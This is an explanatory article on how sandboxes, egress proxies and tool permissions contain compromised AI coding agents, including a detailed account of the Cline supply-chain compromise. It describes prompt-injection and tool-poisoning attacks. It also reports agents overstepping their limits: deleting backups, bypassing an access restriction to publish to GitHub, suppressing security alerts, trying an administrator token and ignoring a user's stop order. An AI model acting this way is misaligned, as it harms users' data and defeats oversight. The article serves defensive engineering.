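# How AI agent sandboxes and tool permissions contain compromises, and who must prove containment

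## What agents, sandboxes and permissions are, and how a compromise spreads

Sandboxes and tool permissions limit what an AI agent can do to the computers and services around it. An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop so that the model can choose and carry out actions through tools. A tool is any function, program or online service the agent can call. Coding agents, which write and run software, usually have access to a developer's command line, files and network.

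Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to repair a failing test. The program around the model, called the harness, sends the model the request and a list of available tools. The model returns text that names a tool and its inputs, for example to open a file or run a command. The harness makes the call, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model, which produces the next call. This may go on for dozens of calls before the model returns a final answer, and the developer may never look at the steps in between.

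A sandbox is an execution environment that restricts which files, networks and system functions the code inside can reach. For the failing test, the operator might run every command in a container or virtual machine that holds a copy of the project folder and nothing else from the laptop. A permission is a rule about which tool calls an agent may make, on what data and with whose authority. Software outside the model enforces the rule, whatever the model writes. The operator might let the agent read bug reports and propose a change, but block any call that would publish the change. A line in the prompt such as "leave the database alone" is not a permission, because the model may not follow it.

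The operator needs both a sandbox and permissions. A sandbox on the laptop does not protect a production database that the agent can reach over the network with a valid password. Permission to run the tests does not limit what the test code does once it starts.

A compromise occurs when an agent, tool or environment acts outside what its operator authorised, whether an outsider or the model itself caused it. Containment means that a compromise inside a stated boundary has no effect outside it. An escape is an effect outside the boundary that the boundary was meant to prevent. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) separates containment from the question of how well a model behaves. A well-behaved model can still take a dangerous action if nothing around it constrains what it does, and an attacker who hijacks a model gains nothing from a call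 that the surrounding system refuses.

### Three sources of compromise

The best-known way to compromise an agent is prompt injection, in which the agent reads outside text in a web page, file or message and follows it as if it were an instruction. This can happen because, as Rashidi explains, a language model processes the developer's request, a web page and the output of a tool as the same kind of token (the unit of text a model handles), and nothing in its architecture marks which of them are commands.

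Attackers already plant instructions for AI agents to follow. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports that the security firm Forever Security found such a file on a customer's computer. The file looked like routine engineering guidelines and directed the agent to install a malicious package. In the firm's tests, OpenAI's Codex complied in more than 90% of attempts. Anthropic's Claude Code complied about half the time with a different file, which the researchers wrote specifically for it. Forever sells protection against such files, and its tests measured how often agents follow well-crafted instructions, not how often developers encounter them.

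A compromise can also start with a malicious or faulty tool. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard under which each tool comes with a description for the model to read. A tool's author can hide instructions in that description. Rashidi cites a study of 1,899 open-source MCP servers in which 5.5% showed this kind of poisoning and 7.2% had conventional security flaws. Sometimes the fault lies in how the agent installs a tool. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes a flaw in four major coding agents that researchers disclosed in September 2026. Plugin marketplaces tied each plugin to a reviewed version of its code, but the agents never checked that they were installing that version, so a developer could choose a reviewed plugin and still run different code.

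A model can also exceed its task without any attacker. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, call this overeager behaviour. They count an action as overeager if the user's request does not authorise it, explicitly or implicitly, and it either changes something or reads from a sensitive place on a list fixed in advance, such as where login keys are stored. An intention that the agent never acts on does not count.

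In one test scenario, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and one is an old-looking backup with the only copy of the production passwords. Three of the four agent products tested deleted the backup. Across 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs, the products that act without stopping to ask took actions outside the bounds of the task in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, compared with 0.2% to 4.5% for OpenHands, which asks before it continues. With the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the product. When the researchers removed a paragraph from the request that spelled out what the user had consented to, Claude Code's rate on matched scenarios rose from 0.0% to 17.1%.

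*SNARE* (2026), a later benchmark of the same behaviour, reports a rate of 19.51% over 10,000 runs. Both benchmarks use scenarios that contain a trap, so neither figure is the failure rate in ordinary use. Agents have also caused real losses. Qu and colleagues cite a Replit agent that destroyed more than 1,200 records in 2025 and a Cursor agent that erased the production database and backup of the software company PocketOS in 2026.

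An overeager agent often uses only access it legitimately holds, so a permission broader than the task requires will not stop it. Other models have bypassed restrictions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model trained for long tasks after failures that its pre-deployment tests had missed. In one case, IT Brief New Zealand reported, the model was told to share its results only in Slack, but it got past a restriction on outside access and posted them to a public GitHub repository. OpenAI concluded that checking whether each action is allowed is insufficient, because a series of allowed actions can work towards an outcome nobody wanted.

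Better training may reduce overeagerness but may do little about a tampered plugin. Isolation limits the damage from all of these sources because it restricts what the code can reach, regardless of why the code ran.

### How a compromise spreads

Security engineers use the term blast radius for everything a compromised agent could read, change or destroy with its access. It often extends far beyond the machine the agent runs on.

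Shared credentials are one reason a compromise can spread, because a password or access token works for whoever presents it, wherever they are. Docker Sandboxes, a product that runs coding agents in small virtual machines, keeps the real keys outside the machine and has a separate program add them to outgoing requests. Even so, PCQuest's *AI API keys at risk* (2026) reports a flaw through which a changed third-party add-on could cause keys to be sent to destinations the developer had never approved, even if no code left the sandbox. The flaw affected 13 service integrations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub, and Docker patched it on 30 November 2026. The researcher who found it demonstrated it with a test key, and the published findings do not confirm widespread exploitation.

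A compromise can spread through shared services between jobs that look separate. If two jobs use the same file store, one may later run what the other wrote.

A compromise can outlast a session through the agent's persistent memory, which includes its saved settings and the instruction files it loads at the start of each session. Help Net Security notes that the file Forever Security found led Codex to change settings that apply to the whole computer, so the attacker's command ran in every later session and in any project.

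A compromise also spreads through the messages agents send each other. IT-Online's *When AI goes rogue, the right words matter* (2026) reports that in October 2026 an OpenAI coding agent misread a ban on Slack messages as covering security alerts and told a second agent to suppress the alerts, although the second agent had identified the action as unsafe. Rashidi cites a formal result that when agents delegate in a chain, one unverifiable agent undermines the checks on every agent after it.

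A compromise spreads furthest through published software. A tampered release runs on the machine of everyone who installs it, with that person's access, and many programs install updates automatically.

### The Cline compromise, December 2025 to February 2026

Cline is an open-source coding agent whose makers had announced five million installs shortly before it was compromised. The compromise combined several of these paths. The maintainers and the researcher who found the weakness both published detailed accounts.

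On 21 December 2025 the maintainers added an AI agent to sort incoming issues, the bug reports and requests that users post on the project's GitHub page. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) explains that anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, that the set-up copied each issue's title into the agent's prompt, and that the agent could run shell commands. No boundary separated a stranger's text from the power to run code. The maintainers' account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), concedes that the arrangement was "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

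The sorting job handled text from strangers. Its permissions let it read the project's code and write to issues, but not change the code. However, GitHub lets all such jobs in a project share a cache, a store of files kept to save time. The job that built Cline's nightly test release held publishing keys and loaded components from that cache, so code running in the sorting job could replace those components with its own.

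Those keys belonged to the nightly test release, but Khan points out that they could also publish the production release. The two extension marketplaces tie a key to the publisher rather than to one product, and on npm, the public library that distributes Cline's command-line version, the nightly and production releases shared one package.

Khan reported all this on 1 January 2026 and wrote again on 8 January, 18 January and 7 February without a substantive reply. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) searched GitHub's public archive and found that an unknown account had opened an issue with an injected title on 28 January (UTC). The title's wording matched tests that Khan had run in a publicly visible copy of the project. Khan saw suspicious failures in the nightly job between 31 January and 3 February.

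Khan went public on 9 February. Within 30 minutes the maintainers removed the sorting job and began to replace their keys, but they deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. They had checked npm's management page, which showed no active tokens and did not list the exposed one. On 10 February an anonymous correspondent told Khan that stolen keys still worked. Khan passed the message on, and Cline answered the next day that the replacement was complete, but it had not tested the old key itself.

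At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, found that earlier releases carried signed evidence of the automated process that built them, but this one did not. npm accepted it anyway, so anyone with the token could publish a release. Likhith's company, StepSecurity, flagged the release after 14 minutes. It stayed available for about eight hours, and users downloaded it roughly 4,000 times.

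The release differed from its predecessor only in that it also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) rates the severity as low, and Rizwan stresses that no malicious code reached anyone. Likhith objects that OpenClaw runs permanently in the background with broad access to the machine, and Bargury thinks the low rating is plainly wrong. The rating is defensible for what the intruder chose to add, but it is a poor measure of the intruder's access, since they could have published anything with the same token.

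The dates and the matching technique make the sorting agent the likely way in, but this remains an inference. The injected issue and the unauthorised release are on record. However, Khan, Rizwan and Bargury published no log of the token leaving Cline's systems, and Bargury could not recover the scripts that the attacker had deleted. Before Bargury found the issue, Khan had called the sorting agent only the most obvious way in.

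### The four parts of a containment claim

Cline made several reassuring statements during these weeks, and most of them were true. They failed as assurances because each left something out.

Anyone who claims that a compromise was contained has to specify the boundary. Rizwan writes that the sorting job had no permission to push code and that nobody altered the source repository. Containment held at the repository but failed at the published package, which is what users install.

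It also has to specify the adversary. In its first reply to Khan, Cline mentioned that production releases needed a maintainer's approval. That rule stops someone who goes through the release process, but a thief with a publishing token can publish without going through it.

Configuration matters just as much. *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Forever Security found ways for a web page or local file to get past the browsers built into five coding assistants. Anthropic and Microsoft declined the firm's reports because the user had marked the project folder as trusted. Forever's researcher replied that everyone clicks "Trust" because the assistants are unusable otherwise. He gave no figures, but if he is right, the protection the vendors claim applies only to a configuration that hardly anyone uses.

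Finally, a claim holds only for the period it covers. On 11 February Cline told Khan that it had audited every release from 21 December to 9 February and found no unauthorised ones. An unauthorised release followed on 17 February. An update can also make a claim invalid. In the Docker flaw, a developer's approval of an add-on carried over to a changed version without a new request.

A complete claim for Cline would have been roughly that code the sorting agent runs cannot alter any published Cline package, even if a hostile stranger writes the issue. The claim would have applied only until someone changed the tools, cache or keys from their 21 December setup. It was false on the day the agent went live. To check it, an engineer would have had to find out what else used the cache.

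## How sandboxes isolate the code an agent runs

When an agent requests to run a project's tests, the harness starts a process, which is a running program with its own memory. The process cannot use the disk or the network card directly. It has to make a system call, such as "open this file" or "connect to this address", to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel checks whether the user who started the process may do this and, if so, operates the hardware.

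Without a sandbox, the process has all the rights of the developer who started the agent. Suppose the tests load a malicious component that tries to read the developer's login keys, send them to a server on the internet and change a start-up file so that it runs again tomorrow. The kernel treats these as ordinary requests from the developer and grants them all.

A sandbox changes what happens between a program's system call and the hardware. Agent operators mostly use four designs: process restrictions, containers, user-space kernels and small virtual machines. Each has a different trusted base, the components that must work correctly for the sandbox to isolate the code.

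### Operating-system restrictions on a process

The lightest design keeps the same kernel but applies stricter rules to one process. On Linux, Landlock restricts which files a process can reach, and seccomp restricts which system calls it can make. The program bubblewrap gives the process a private view of the machine, which can leave out most folders and the network. macOS has a built-in framework, Seatbelt, that enforces a written profile of permitted operations.

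If the rules exclude the key file, the kernel blocks the malicious component from opening it. The same rules apply to every process the command starts. This matters, according to NVIDIA, because a harness can inspect a command before it runs but cannot control what the command starts afterwards, and attackers often call a restricted tool through an approved one.

A flaw in the coding agent Cursor shows how a check in the harness can fail. *Your AI Agent Will Run Untrusted Code. Now What?* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes how Cursor compared each command with a list of approved ones. The check failed because an earlier command could change settings that an approved command relied on, making the approved command do something its name did not suggest.

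Containment in this design depends on the whole kernel, the rules and the harness that applies them all working correctly. The sandbox slows programs only a little because no second system has to start. Compatibility is a bigger problem. Anthropic, whose Claude Code uses Seatbelt and bubblewrap, lists Docker and the file-watching program Watchman as incompatible with its sandbox, and most database drivers cannot connect from inside it. Recent versions of Ubuntu Linux also stop bubblewrap from creating its private view until an administrator grants an exception.

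Agent developers change these mechanisms over time. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) found that Codex on Linux used Landlock to restrict file access and seccomp to block network calls. The July 2026 version of OpenAI's *Permissions* describes bubblewrap with seccomp as the main method and Landlock as the fallback for systems that cannot support that method.

This design usually fails because the rules allow more than the operator realised. For example, Anthropic warns that letting sandboxed code reach the local connection programs use to control Docker effectively gives the code access to the whole host. Cohen and Fogel add that services running code for many customers cannot rely on process restrictions, which work only on a local machine.

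### Containers

A container packages a program with the files it needs, so the code inside runs in what looks like its own small system instead of the developer's laptop. Its processes are ordinary processes on the host and share the host's kernel. Like bubblewrap, container software uses Linux kernel features that can show different groups of processes different files, process lists and networks.

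Containers share the host's kernel because this saves the time and memory needed to start another operating system. Daytona, a service that runs agents' code in containers, starts one in about 90 milliseconds, according to Cohen and Fogel.

In a container, the malicious component usually finds no key file because the operator never put one there, but its system calls still go to the host's kernel. If the component can trigger a flaw in that kernel, it may gain control of the host and every other container on it. The trusted base therefore includes the host's kernel, the container's configuration and the runtime, the program that sets up the container.

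The runtime can fail even when the kernel works correctly. Rashidi confirmed a 2024 flaw in runc, a runtime that many agent sandboxes depend on. The flaw left open a link to the host's files that operators assumed was closed, and a specially prepared container could use it to reach the host's file system. The runc developers have since fixed the flaw, but in tests built for the purpose, capable models can find and exploit known container weaknesses.

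A container protects a key file kept outside it from code that cannot escape the container, so Cohen and Fogel's conclusion that containers are not security boundaries is too strong if it means they stop nothing. OpenClaw, the agent that the intruder added to Cline's release, offers an optional container for each session. Sophos quotes OpenClaw's makers, who describe this container as "not a perfect security boundary" but one that materially limits access.

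### A kernel that runs as an ordinary program

gVisor is a program that stands between the sandboxed code and the host's kernel. It carries out much of the work of a Linux kernel itself, but it runs as an ordinary program, without a kernel's direct control of the hardware. Engineers call this a user-space kernel.

When the tests open a file, gVisor handles the system call itself. It uses a much smaller set of the host kernel's operations than Linux normally offers, so a flaw in a rarely used part of that kernel is harder to reach from inside the sandbox.

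The trusted base is gVisor and the parts of the host's kernel that it still uses. It typically fails through an error in how gVisor handles a system call, and Cohen and Fogel point out that gVisor's correctness becomes critical to security. The extra step slows a test suite that opens thousands of small files more than one that mainly calculates, and software that needs a call gVisor does not support will fail. The cloud company Modal runs more than 20,000 containers this way, so these drawbacks are acceptable for at least some large services.

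### Small virtual machines

A virtual machine has its own kernel. A hypervisor, the software that divides one physical computer into several virtual ones, uses processor features to isolate them from each other. Firecracker creates small virtual machines with few virtual devices, which leaves less code that could contain a flaw. Kata Containers runs ordinary containers inside small virtual machines.

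When the tests open a file, the virtual machine's own kernel handles the request and reads from a virtual disk. If the malicious component exploits a flaw in that kernel, it controls the virtual machine but not the host. To reach the host, it needs a second flaw, in the hypervisor or a virtual device. The trusted base is the processor's separation features, the hypervisor with its virtual devices, and the part of the host's system that supports them.

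Start-up time is no longer a strong argument against this design. Cohen and Fogel report that E2B, another service for agents, starts a Firecracker machine in about 150 milliseconds, 60 milliseconds longer than Daytona's figure for a container. The remaining drawbacks are the memory a second kernel uses, more work for the operator and, at some services, a limit on session length, which is 24 hours at E2B.

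A virtual machine often fails to protect what the operator puts inside it. Cohen and Fogel note that a virtual machine containing cloud credentials is not meaningfully safer than a container with the same credentials. A virtual machine also cannot protect keys that another program handles outside it, as in the Docker flaw described in the previous section.

### Choosing a design

Engineers generally rank small virtual machines above gVisor, and gVisor above containers, because each exposes less of the host to hostile code than the next. They base this ranking mainly on reasoning about the designs. Across 39 papers, Rashidi found that researchers almost never test isolation systems and permission systems against each other on a shared benchmark. Cohen and Fogel, who work in the security industry, compared the features of 14 products but did not run the same attacks on all of them.

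The UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice in August 2026 that applies to all these designs. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports that the NCSC advises always running agents in a sandbox. The NCSC's scale for isolating the computer itself ranges from no isolation, where the agent runs alongside other work, to dedicated hardware. It advises organisations to decide how much autonomy an agent needs and how much risk they accept before choosing controls.

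The NCSC also recommends several layers of isolation and regular configuration checks, because an agent might find a weakness in any one layer. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* adds that operators should, where possible, separate the workspace where an agent acts from the service that runs the model. A compromise of the workspace then does not automatically reach that service.

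### What the code can read and write

Most sandboxes for coding agents restrict writing more than reading. In Claude Code's sandbox, commands can write to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. They can read the whole computer except certain denied directories. By default, they can read the folders that hold cloud and remote-login keys, according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*. Cohen and Fogel's comparison, however, lists Claude Code as reading only the project folder, so an operator who relied on the comparison could leave those keys exposed.

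Blocking the network does not fully protect a file that commands can read. The harness returns a command's output to the model, so a key that a command prints enters the model's context. The agent can then copy the key into a call to a tool that runs outside the sandbox.

Code in the sandbox can also get around the boundary by changing a file that later runs outside it. A developer's computer runs some files automatically, such as start-up scripts and the small programs that Git, the version-control system, runs when someone saves a change. Anthropic therefore blocks writes to many such files, even inside the project folder, and to Claude Code's own settings. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes similar protection for Git's records and Codex's settings.

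These protections cannot cover everything the agent writes, because its job is to change the project. If the agent adds a harmful line to a build script and the developer runs the build in an ordinary terminal, the line runs with the developer's permissions. The developer has to review the changes before running the build, or run it in a sandbox too.

Dartmouth's *Securing Agentic Workflows* warns that a sandbox used for a long time accumulates downloaded components, generated scripts and saved tokens, which make it a valuable target. Dartmouth recommends destroying the sandbox after each task, or at least regularly restoring it to a known state.

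### Egress proxies and allow-lists

An operator can block all egress, which is network traffic that leaves the sandbox. The NCSC considers this the most robust choice for particularly high-risk work, with the necessary tools and information downloaded in advance. OpenAI applies a similar idea in the cloud version of Codex, where a set-up phase can use the network to install components and the agent then works offline by default. OpenAI removes the secrets needed for set-up before the agent starts.

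Many jobs need some network access. A proxy, which is a program that makes connections for other programs, can control that access. In Claude Code's sandbox on Linux, a command can reach the network only through a proxy that runs outside the sandbox. The proxy checks the name of the requested site against an allow-list, the list of permitted destinations. A program that cannot use the proxy cannot connect at all, which explains the trouble with database drivers.

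An allow-list is safer than a deny-list because its mistakes are easier to notice. If the operator leaves a necessary site off an allow-list, a job fails and someone adds the site, but a harmful site missing from a deny-list causes no failure until an attacker uses it. Rashidi cites a study that tested 1,709 deny-lists of commands from GitHub. An automated search could get round between 69.0% and 98.6% of them, depending on the type of bypass. The study concerned commands rather than websites, but whoever writes a deny-list for either has to foresee every harmful item.

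A proxy that checks names also has limits:

- **The name may be false.** Claude Code's proxy relies on the site name that the code provides and does not normally look inside encrypted traffic. Anthropic acknowledges that code could potentially use this to reach a site outside the list.
- **The address may change.** Codex checks whether a name leads to a private address before it connects. OpenAI says this reduces the risk that the name leads somewhere else a moment later, but does not remove it.
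- **The site may accept uploads.** An entry for the whole of GitHub lets an agent download public code, but it may also let hostile code send private data to someone else's account.

Operators can reduce the last problem with narrower allowlist entries. The firewall for Copilot cloud agent, GitHub's coding agent, accepts entries for a whole domain or a single path on a website. However, its recommended list, which is on by default, covers package libraries for twelve programming languages and several large container libraries. GitHub describes the firewall as protection for common scenarios and says sophisticated attacks may bypass it.

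### What a sandbox can reach through another service

An allow-list shows where the sandbox can connect directly. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) argues that operators also need to consider where each permitted service can connect, because code in the sandbox might take over that service.

Take a sandbox with two permitted services. Service A is a package proxy, which downloads software from the internet for internal users. It can also reach C, an internal build server. Service B is a test database that cannot open connections to anything else. If R(x) stands for everything that x can connect to directly, then:

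- R(sandbox) = {A, B}
- R(A) = {internet, C}
- R(B) = { }

As long as A and B work as intended, the sandbox can reach only those two services. If the code takes over A, it can also use A's connections, so its reach becomes R(sandbox) ∪ R(A) = {A, B, C, internet}, where ∪ combines the two sets. Taking over B adds no connections, although the attacker could still read or damage the data in B. If the code then takes over C, it gains C's connections.

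The code can use A's internet connection without full control of A if it can trick A into fetching any address the code supplies. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents first reached the internet through a package service on their allow-list.

The operator can reduce what the sandbox can reach by restricting A. If A can connect only to two public package libraries, P and Q, then taking over A lets the sandbox reach only A, B, P and Q, not the general internet. GitLab recommends this restriction and advises operators to block the package proxy's administrative functions, which ordinary downloads never need. It also suggests alerts for unusual traffic, such as connections that stay open or large outbound transfers.

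More broadly, GitLab advises treating any internal service that untrusted code can reach as if it faced the internet. A stronger sandbox does not remove this need, because a small virtual machine and a container with the same allow-list give code the same network access, even though the virtual machine is harder to break out of.

### Default settings of three coding agents

According to their makers' documentation from June to October 2026, Claude Code, Codex and Copilot cloud agent differ in whether their sandbox is on by default, though users may assume it is. In this comparison, Claude Code and Codex run on the developer's own machine, while Copilot's agent runs in an environment that GitHub provides.

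| | Claude Code | Codex | Copilot cloud agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection at first start | Sandbox off | Sandbox on | Firewall on |
| Network access for commands | No sandbox limit at first; once the sandbox is on, the allow-list starts empty | Off | GitHub's recommended allow-list |
| Outside the command sandbox or firewall | File and web tools, MCP servers and some helper programs | MCP servers, app connectors and browser tools | MCP servers and configured set-up steps |
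| Who can remove the protection | The user; the agent can also try to rerun a blocked command outside | The user; the agent can request an exception | A repository administrator, unless the organisation has fixed the setting |

By default, Claude Code runs commands without its sandbox if a necessary component is missing or the system does not support it, even after the user has turned the sandbox on. Anthropic offers a setting that makes the program stop instead. The sandbox is not available on native Windows. OpenAI states that Codex, by contrast, refuses to run a command when the platform cannot enforce the chosen rules.

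Claude can also retry a blocked command outside the sandbox. In the standard manual mode, the user sees a prompt that marks the command as unsandboxed. In automatic mode, a separate model reviews the retry, and in the mode that bypasses permissions, the command runs without a prompt. An existing rule that approves the command also approves the retry, and many users may not know that a rule they wrote to avoid repeated prompts has this effect. Users can disable these retries.

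A project's settings file can loosen parts of Claude Code's sandbox, for example by naming commands that should run outside it, unless managed or command-line settings make the sandbox mandatory. A developer who downloads a stranger's project should therefore check that file before starting the agent.

By default, Codex needs the user's approval to act outside the sandbox. The user can have a second model review eligible requests instead. A single option, which OpenAI labels dangerous, turns off both the sandbox and the approval prompts. Turning on only network access gives commands unrestricted outbound access, because the proxy that enforces the allow-list is a separate feature that is off by default.

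GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) announced in April that organisations could set the agent's firewall for all their projects at once. By default, the firewall is still configured separately for each project, so a company that wants the same protection everywhere has to change that default.

All three products exempt MCP servers from the controls they apply to ordinary commands. In Claude Code, a local MCP server runs with the user's full access, so a hijacked agent may be able to use the server to read files that sandboxed commands cannot open. Anthropic offers a separate sandbox runtime, still a research preview, that can wrap the whole agent process, including the servers it starts locally. The runtime denies network access by default.

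A protective setting also has to take effect before a project can do harm. Rashidi confirmed two Claude Code flaws that Anthropic has since fixed. Before the user had accepted a project as trusted, one flaw let the project's code run, and the other let a malicious project obtain data, including keys. Both came from wrongly assuming that opening a project was harmless until the user answered the question about trust.

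### Does strict isolation make agents useless?

Developers have reason to object to strict isolation, because an agent that cannot start containers, query a database or download a package may be unable to finish ordinary work. Makers usually solve this by allowing exceptions, which can remove much of the protection. In Claude Code, a command excluded from the sandbox runs with the user's full access. Anthropic warns that if an excluded program runs files from the project folder, Claude can write such a file and then run it outside the sandbox.

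The alternative to sandboxing is often a long series of approval prompts. Rashidi cites a review of 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent frameworks, which found that users routinely had to choose between unrestricted file access and constant requests for approval. Prompts protect users only if they read them, and Dartmouth's guidance warns that people who must approve everything start clicking without reading, though it offers no measurements.

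A sandbox can replace many permission prompts because the user approves a boundary once instead of every command inside it. Claude Code can run most sandboxed commands without asking, but it needs a decision when a command tries to reach a new site or leave the sandbox. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* claims that this reduces interruptions and lets the agent work more autonomously.

OpenAI uses a similar arrangement for its own staff. Codex must run in a sandbox, where it can contact expected destinations but needs approval to contact unfamiliar ones. OpenAI says Codex can complete common work under these rules. This is the company's account of its own product, but it shows that a company that depends heavily on coding agents does not consider unrestricted network access necessary.

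Isolation can also slow an agent down. Rashidi reports that IsolateGPT, a research system that separates the third-party apps an agent uses, added less than 30% overhead on most tested queries. That may be acceptable for an unattended job, but less so for a developer waiting for each answer.

Approval prompts are still useful inside a sandbox. A sandbox that lets an agent write to the project folder also lets it delete the only copy of a file there, as agents did in the tests by Qu and colleagues. A prompt gives the user a chance to stop the deletion.

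Operators can add a way to undo this kind of damage. Rashidi describes DeltaBox, a research system that saves only the differences between successive states of the sandbox and can restore an earlier state within milliseconds. Another design groups actions so that the system can reverse them together, and its developers report that every rollback succeeded in their own evaluation. Such systems can restore a deleted file but cannot retrieve a key that has already left the sandbox.

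## How tool permissions and credentials limit what a hijacked agent can do

A perfect sandbox would confine an agent to the services its operator allowed, but it would not control what the agent does with them. An assistant that manages someone's bookings needs to reach the booking service and cancel bookings, so it could cancel the wrong one without leaving the sandbox.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, 2026) distinguishes containment failures, in which an agent reaches a system it should not have been able to reach, from authority failures, in which an agent misuses access it legitimately holds. CoSAI's example, taken from an ABC Australia report of August 2026, is a consumer agent built on Claude that was booking a gym class. The agent discovered that the gym's booking service did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and it cancelled a stranger's reservation without being asked.

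CoSAI concludes that no isolation boundary would have stopped the agent from cancelling someone else's reservation. Blocking the gym's site would have prevented it, but then the agent could not have booked the class. The agent's access specified which functions of the service it could call, but not whose reservations it could change. The gym was also at fault, because its service should have refused the request. An operator cannot fix someone else's service, but can put a check in front of it that blocks requests to cancel any booking except the user's own.

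### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that someone induces to use its legitimate authority on their behalf. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) retells Norm Hardy's original example, which predates AI agents. A compiler (a program that translates source code) could write to a system folder because it kept usage statistics there. A user told the compiler to save its debugging output under the name of a billing file in the same folder. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the file.

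*Proof-of-Continuity* defines the problem formally. Let U be the user, D the deputy and (o, r) a right r over an object o, such as the right to write to the billing file. D is a confused deputy if:

- (o, r) ∉ Priv(U), so the user does not have the right
- (o, r) ∈ Priv(D), so the deputy does
- U sends D a request, and D exercises (o, r) as a consequence

When the deputy is an agent, U can be anyone whose text it reads. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee who asks an agent to list everyone's salary from a personnel database that the agent can open but the employee cannot. U can also be a stranger whose email the agent reads. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that such a request arrives inside a document, email or tool response, not as an explicit call that a service could check. The agent's decision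 also depends on the wording of its prompt and on chance, so an operator cannot predict from the code which requests the agent will follow.

The compiler could have checked the user's rights before opening the file. A language model cannot reliably identify whose request it is following, so software outside the model has to check the requester's rights.

### Rules for each tool call

Coding agents such as Claude Code use three kinds of permission rule. An allow rule lets the harness make a tool call without asking, an ask rule makes it wait for the user's decision, and a deny rule makes it refuse. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, built a program that applies such rules to MCP tools. If several rules match a call, the strictest one applies. If none matches, the program asks the user, so a call the operator forgot to cover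 still needs approval.

The harness has to enforce these rules. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. An ask rule in the harness would have blocked each deletion until she approved it.

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compared written rules with an enforced gate for several coding agents. The agents attempted so few forbidden actions that the comparison was inconclusive by its own criteria. In one case, however, an agent tried different credentials, including an administrator's token from a backup file, and the gate refused it seven times. The gate worked because it blocked the action regardless of the credential.

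A rule that names only the tool may be too broad. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) distinguishes between giving an agent a tool and authorising a particular call with particular values. A refund tool may reject a badly formatted account number, but it will accept an attacker's account number if the format is correct. Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of three popular agent toolkits: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer choose the agent's tools, but none checked by default whether the values in each call were authorised.

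Mellafe Zuvic's control, ScopeGate, compares each call with a policy that the model cannot change. For a payment, the policy might list the permitted accounts and set a maximum amount. ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attempts to bypass it and all 29 unauthorised calls by a model that could adapt to refusals. An earlier version had failed because its check on the amount accepted a value that was not a number. Mellafe Zuvic tested his own software with simulated payments, but the results show that a fixed check can block an unauthorised payment even after an attacker has hijacked the model.

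Users often write permission rules that are much too broad. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. It also reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python. An interpreter runs whatever code it receives, so allowing one is almost the same as allowing any command. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that "always allow" choices reduce interruptions but silently widen what the user trusts.

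### Identities, tokens and isolated tools

Permission rules control what the harness will do for the agent, but a service will do whatever the credentials allow for anyone who presents them. An agent that uses an employee's own login has all the employee's rights, and the service's logs don't show which of them acted. If the agent has its own identity, the operator can give it fewer rights and revoke them without locking out the employee. CoSAI recommends a separate identity for each agent and credentials that cover one task and expire when it ends.

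A short token lifetime matters most when someone steals the token and uses it elsewhere, a threat that *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes. According to CoSAI, a fixed database password and a reusable key for the private network made the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 more damaging.

Narrow credentials can interrupt legitimate work. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tested models that choose the permissions for a task. Claude Haiku 4.5 removed at least one necessary permission in 11% of tasks, and a specially trained smaller model did so in 21%. The smaller model was better at withholding permissions the task did not need, so an operator must choose between more failed tasks and more unnecessary access.

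A proxy outside the sandbox can keep the key away from the agent, as in Docker Sandboxes. A hijacked agent then has no key to copy, but it can still ask the proxy for anything the key permits. The proxy therefore has to check each request, including its destination. The flaw described earlier arose in this check.

Operators can also give each MCP server its own sandbox, credential and allow-list. A compromised calendar server then cannot read the mail server's token or use its network access. But the same model still reads output from both servers, so hostile text from the calendar server can cause the agent to send an email. The mail server receives this as an ordinary request from its usual client. Operators therefore also need rules for the calls between tools.

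Those rules cannot safely rely on a tool's own description. Yan notes that no central authority verifies whether MCP descriptions are complete. When Yan had a model categorize tools from their descriptions, a rule blocking a category would have missed 14% of the tools that belonged in it.

### Passing authority to sub-agents

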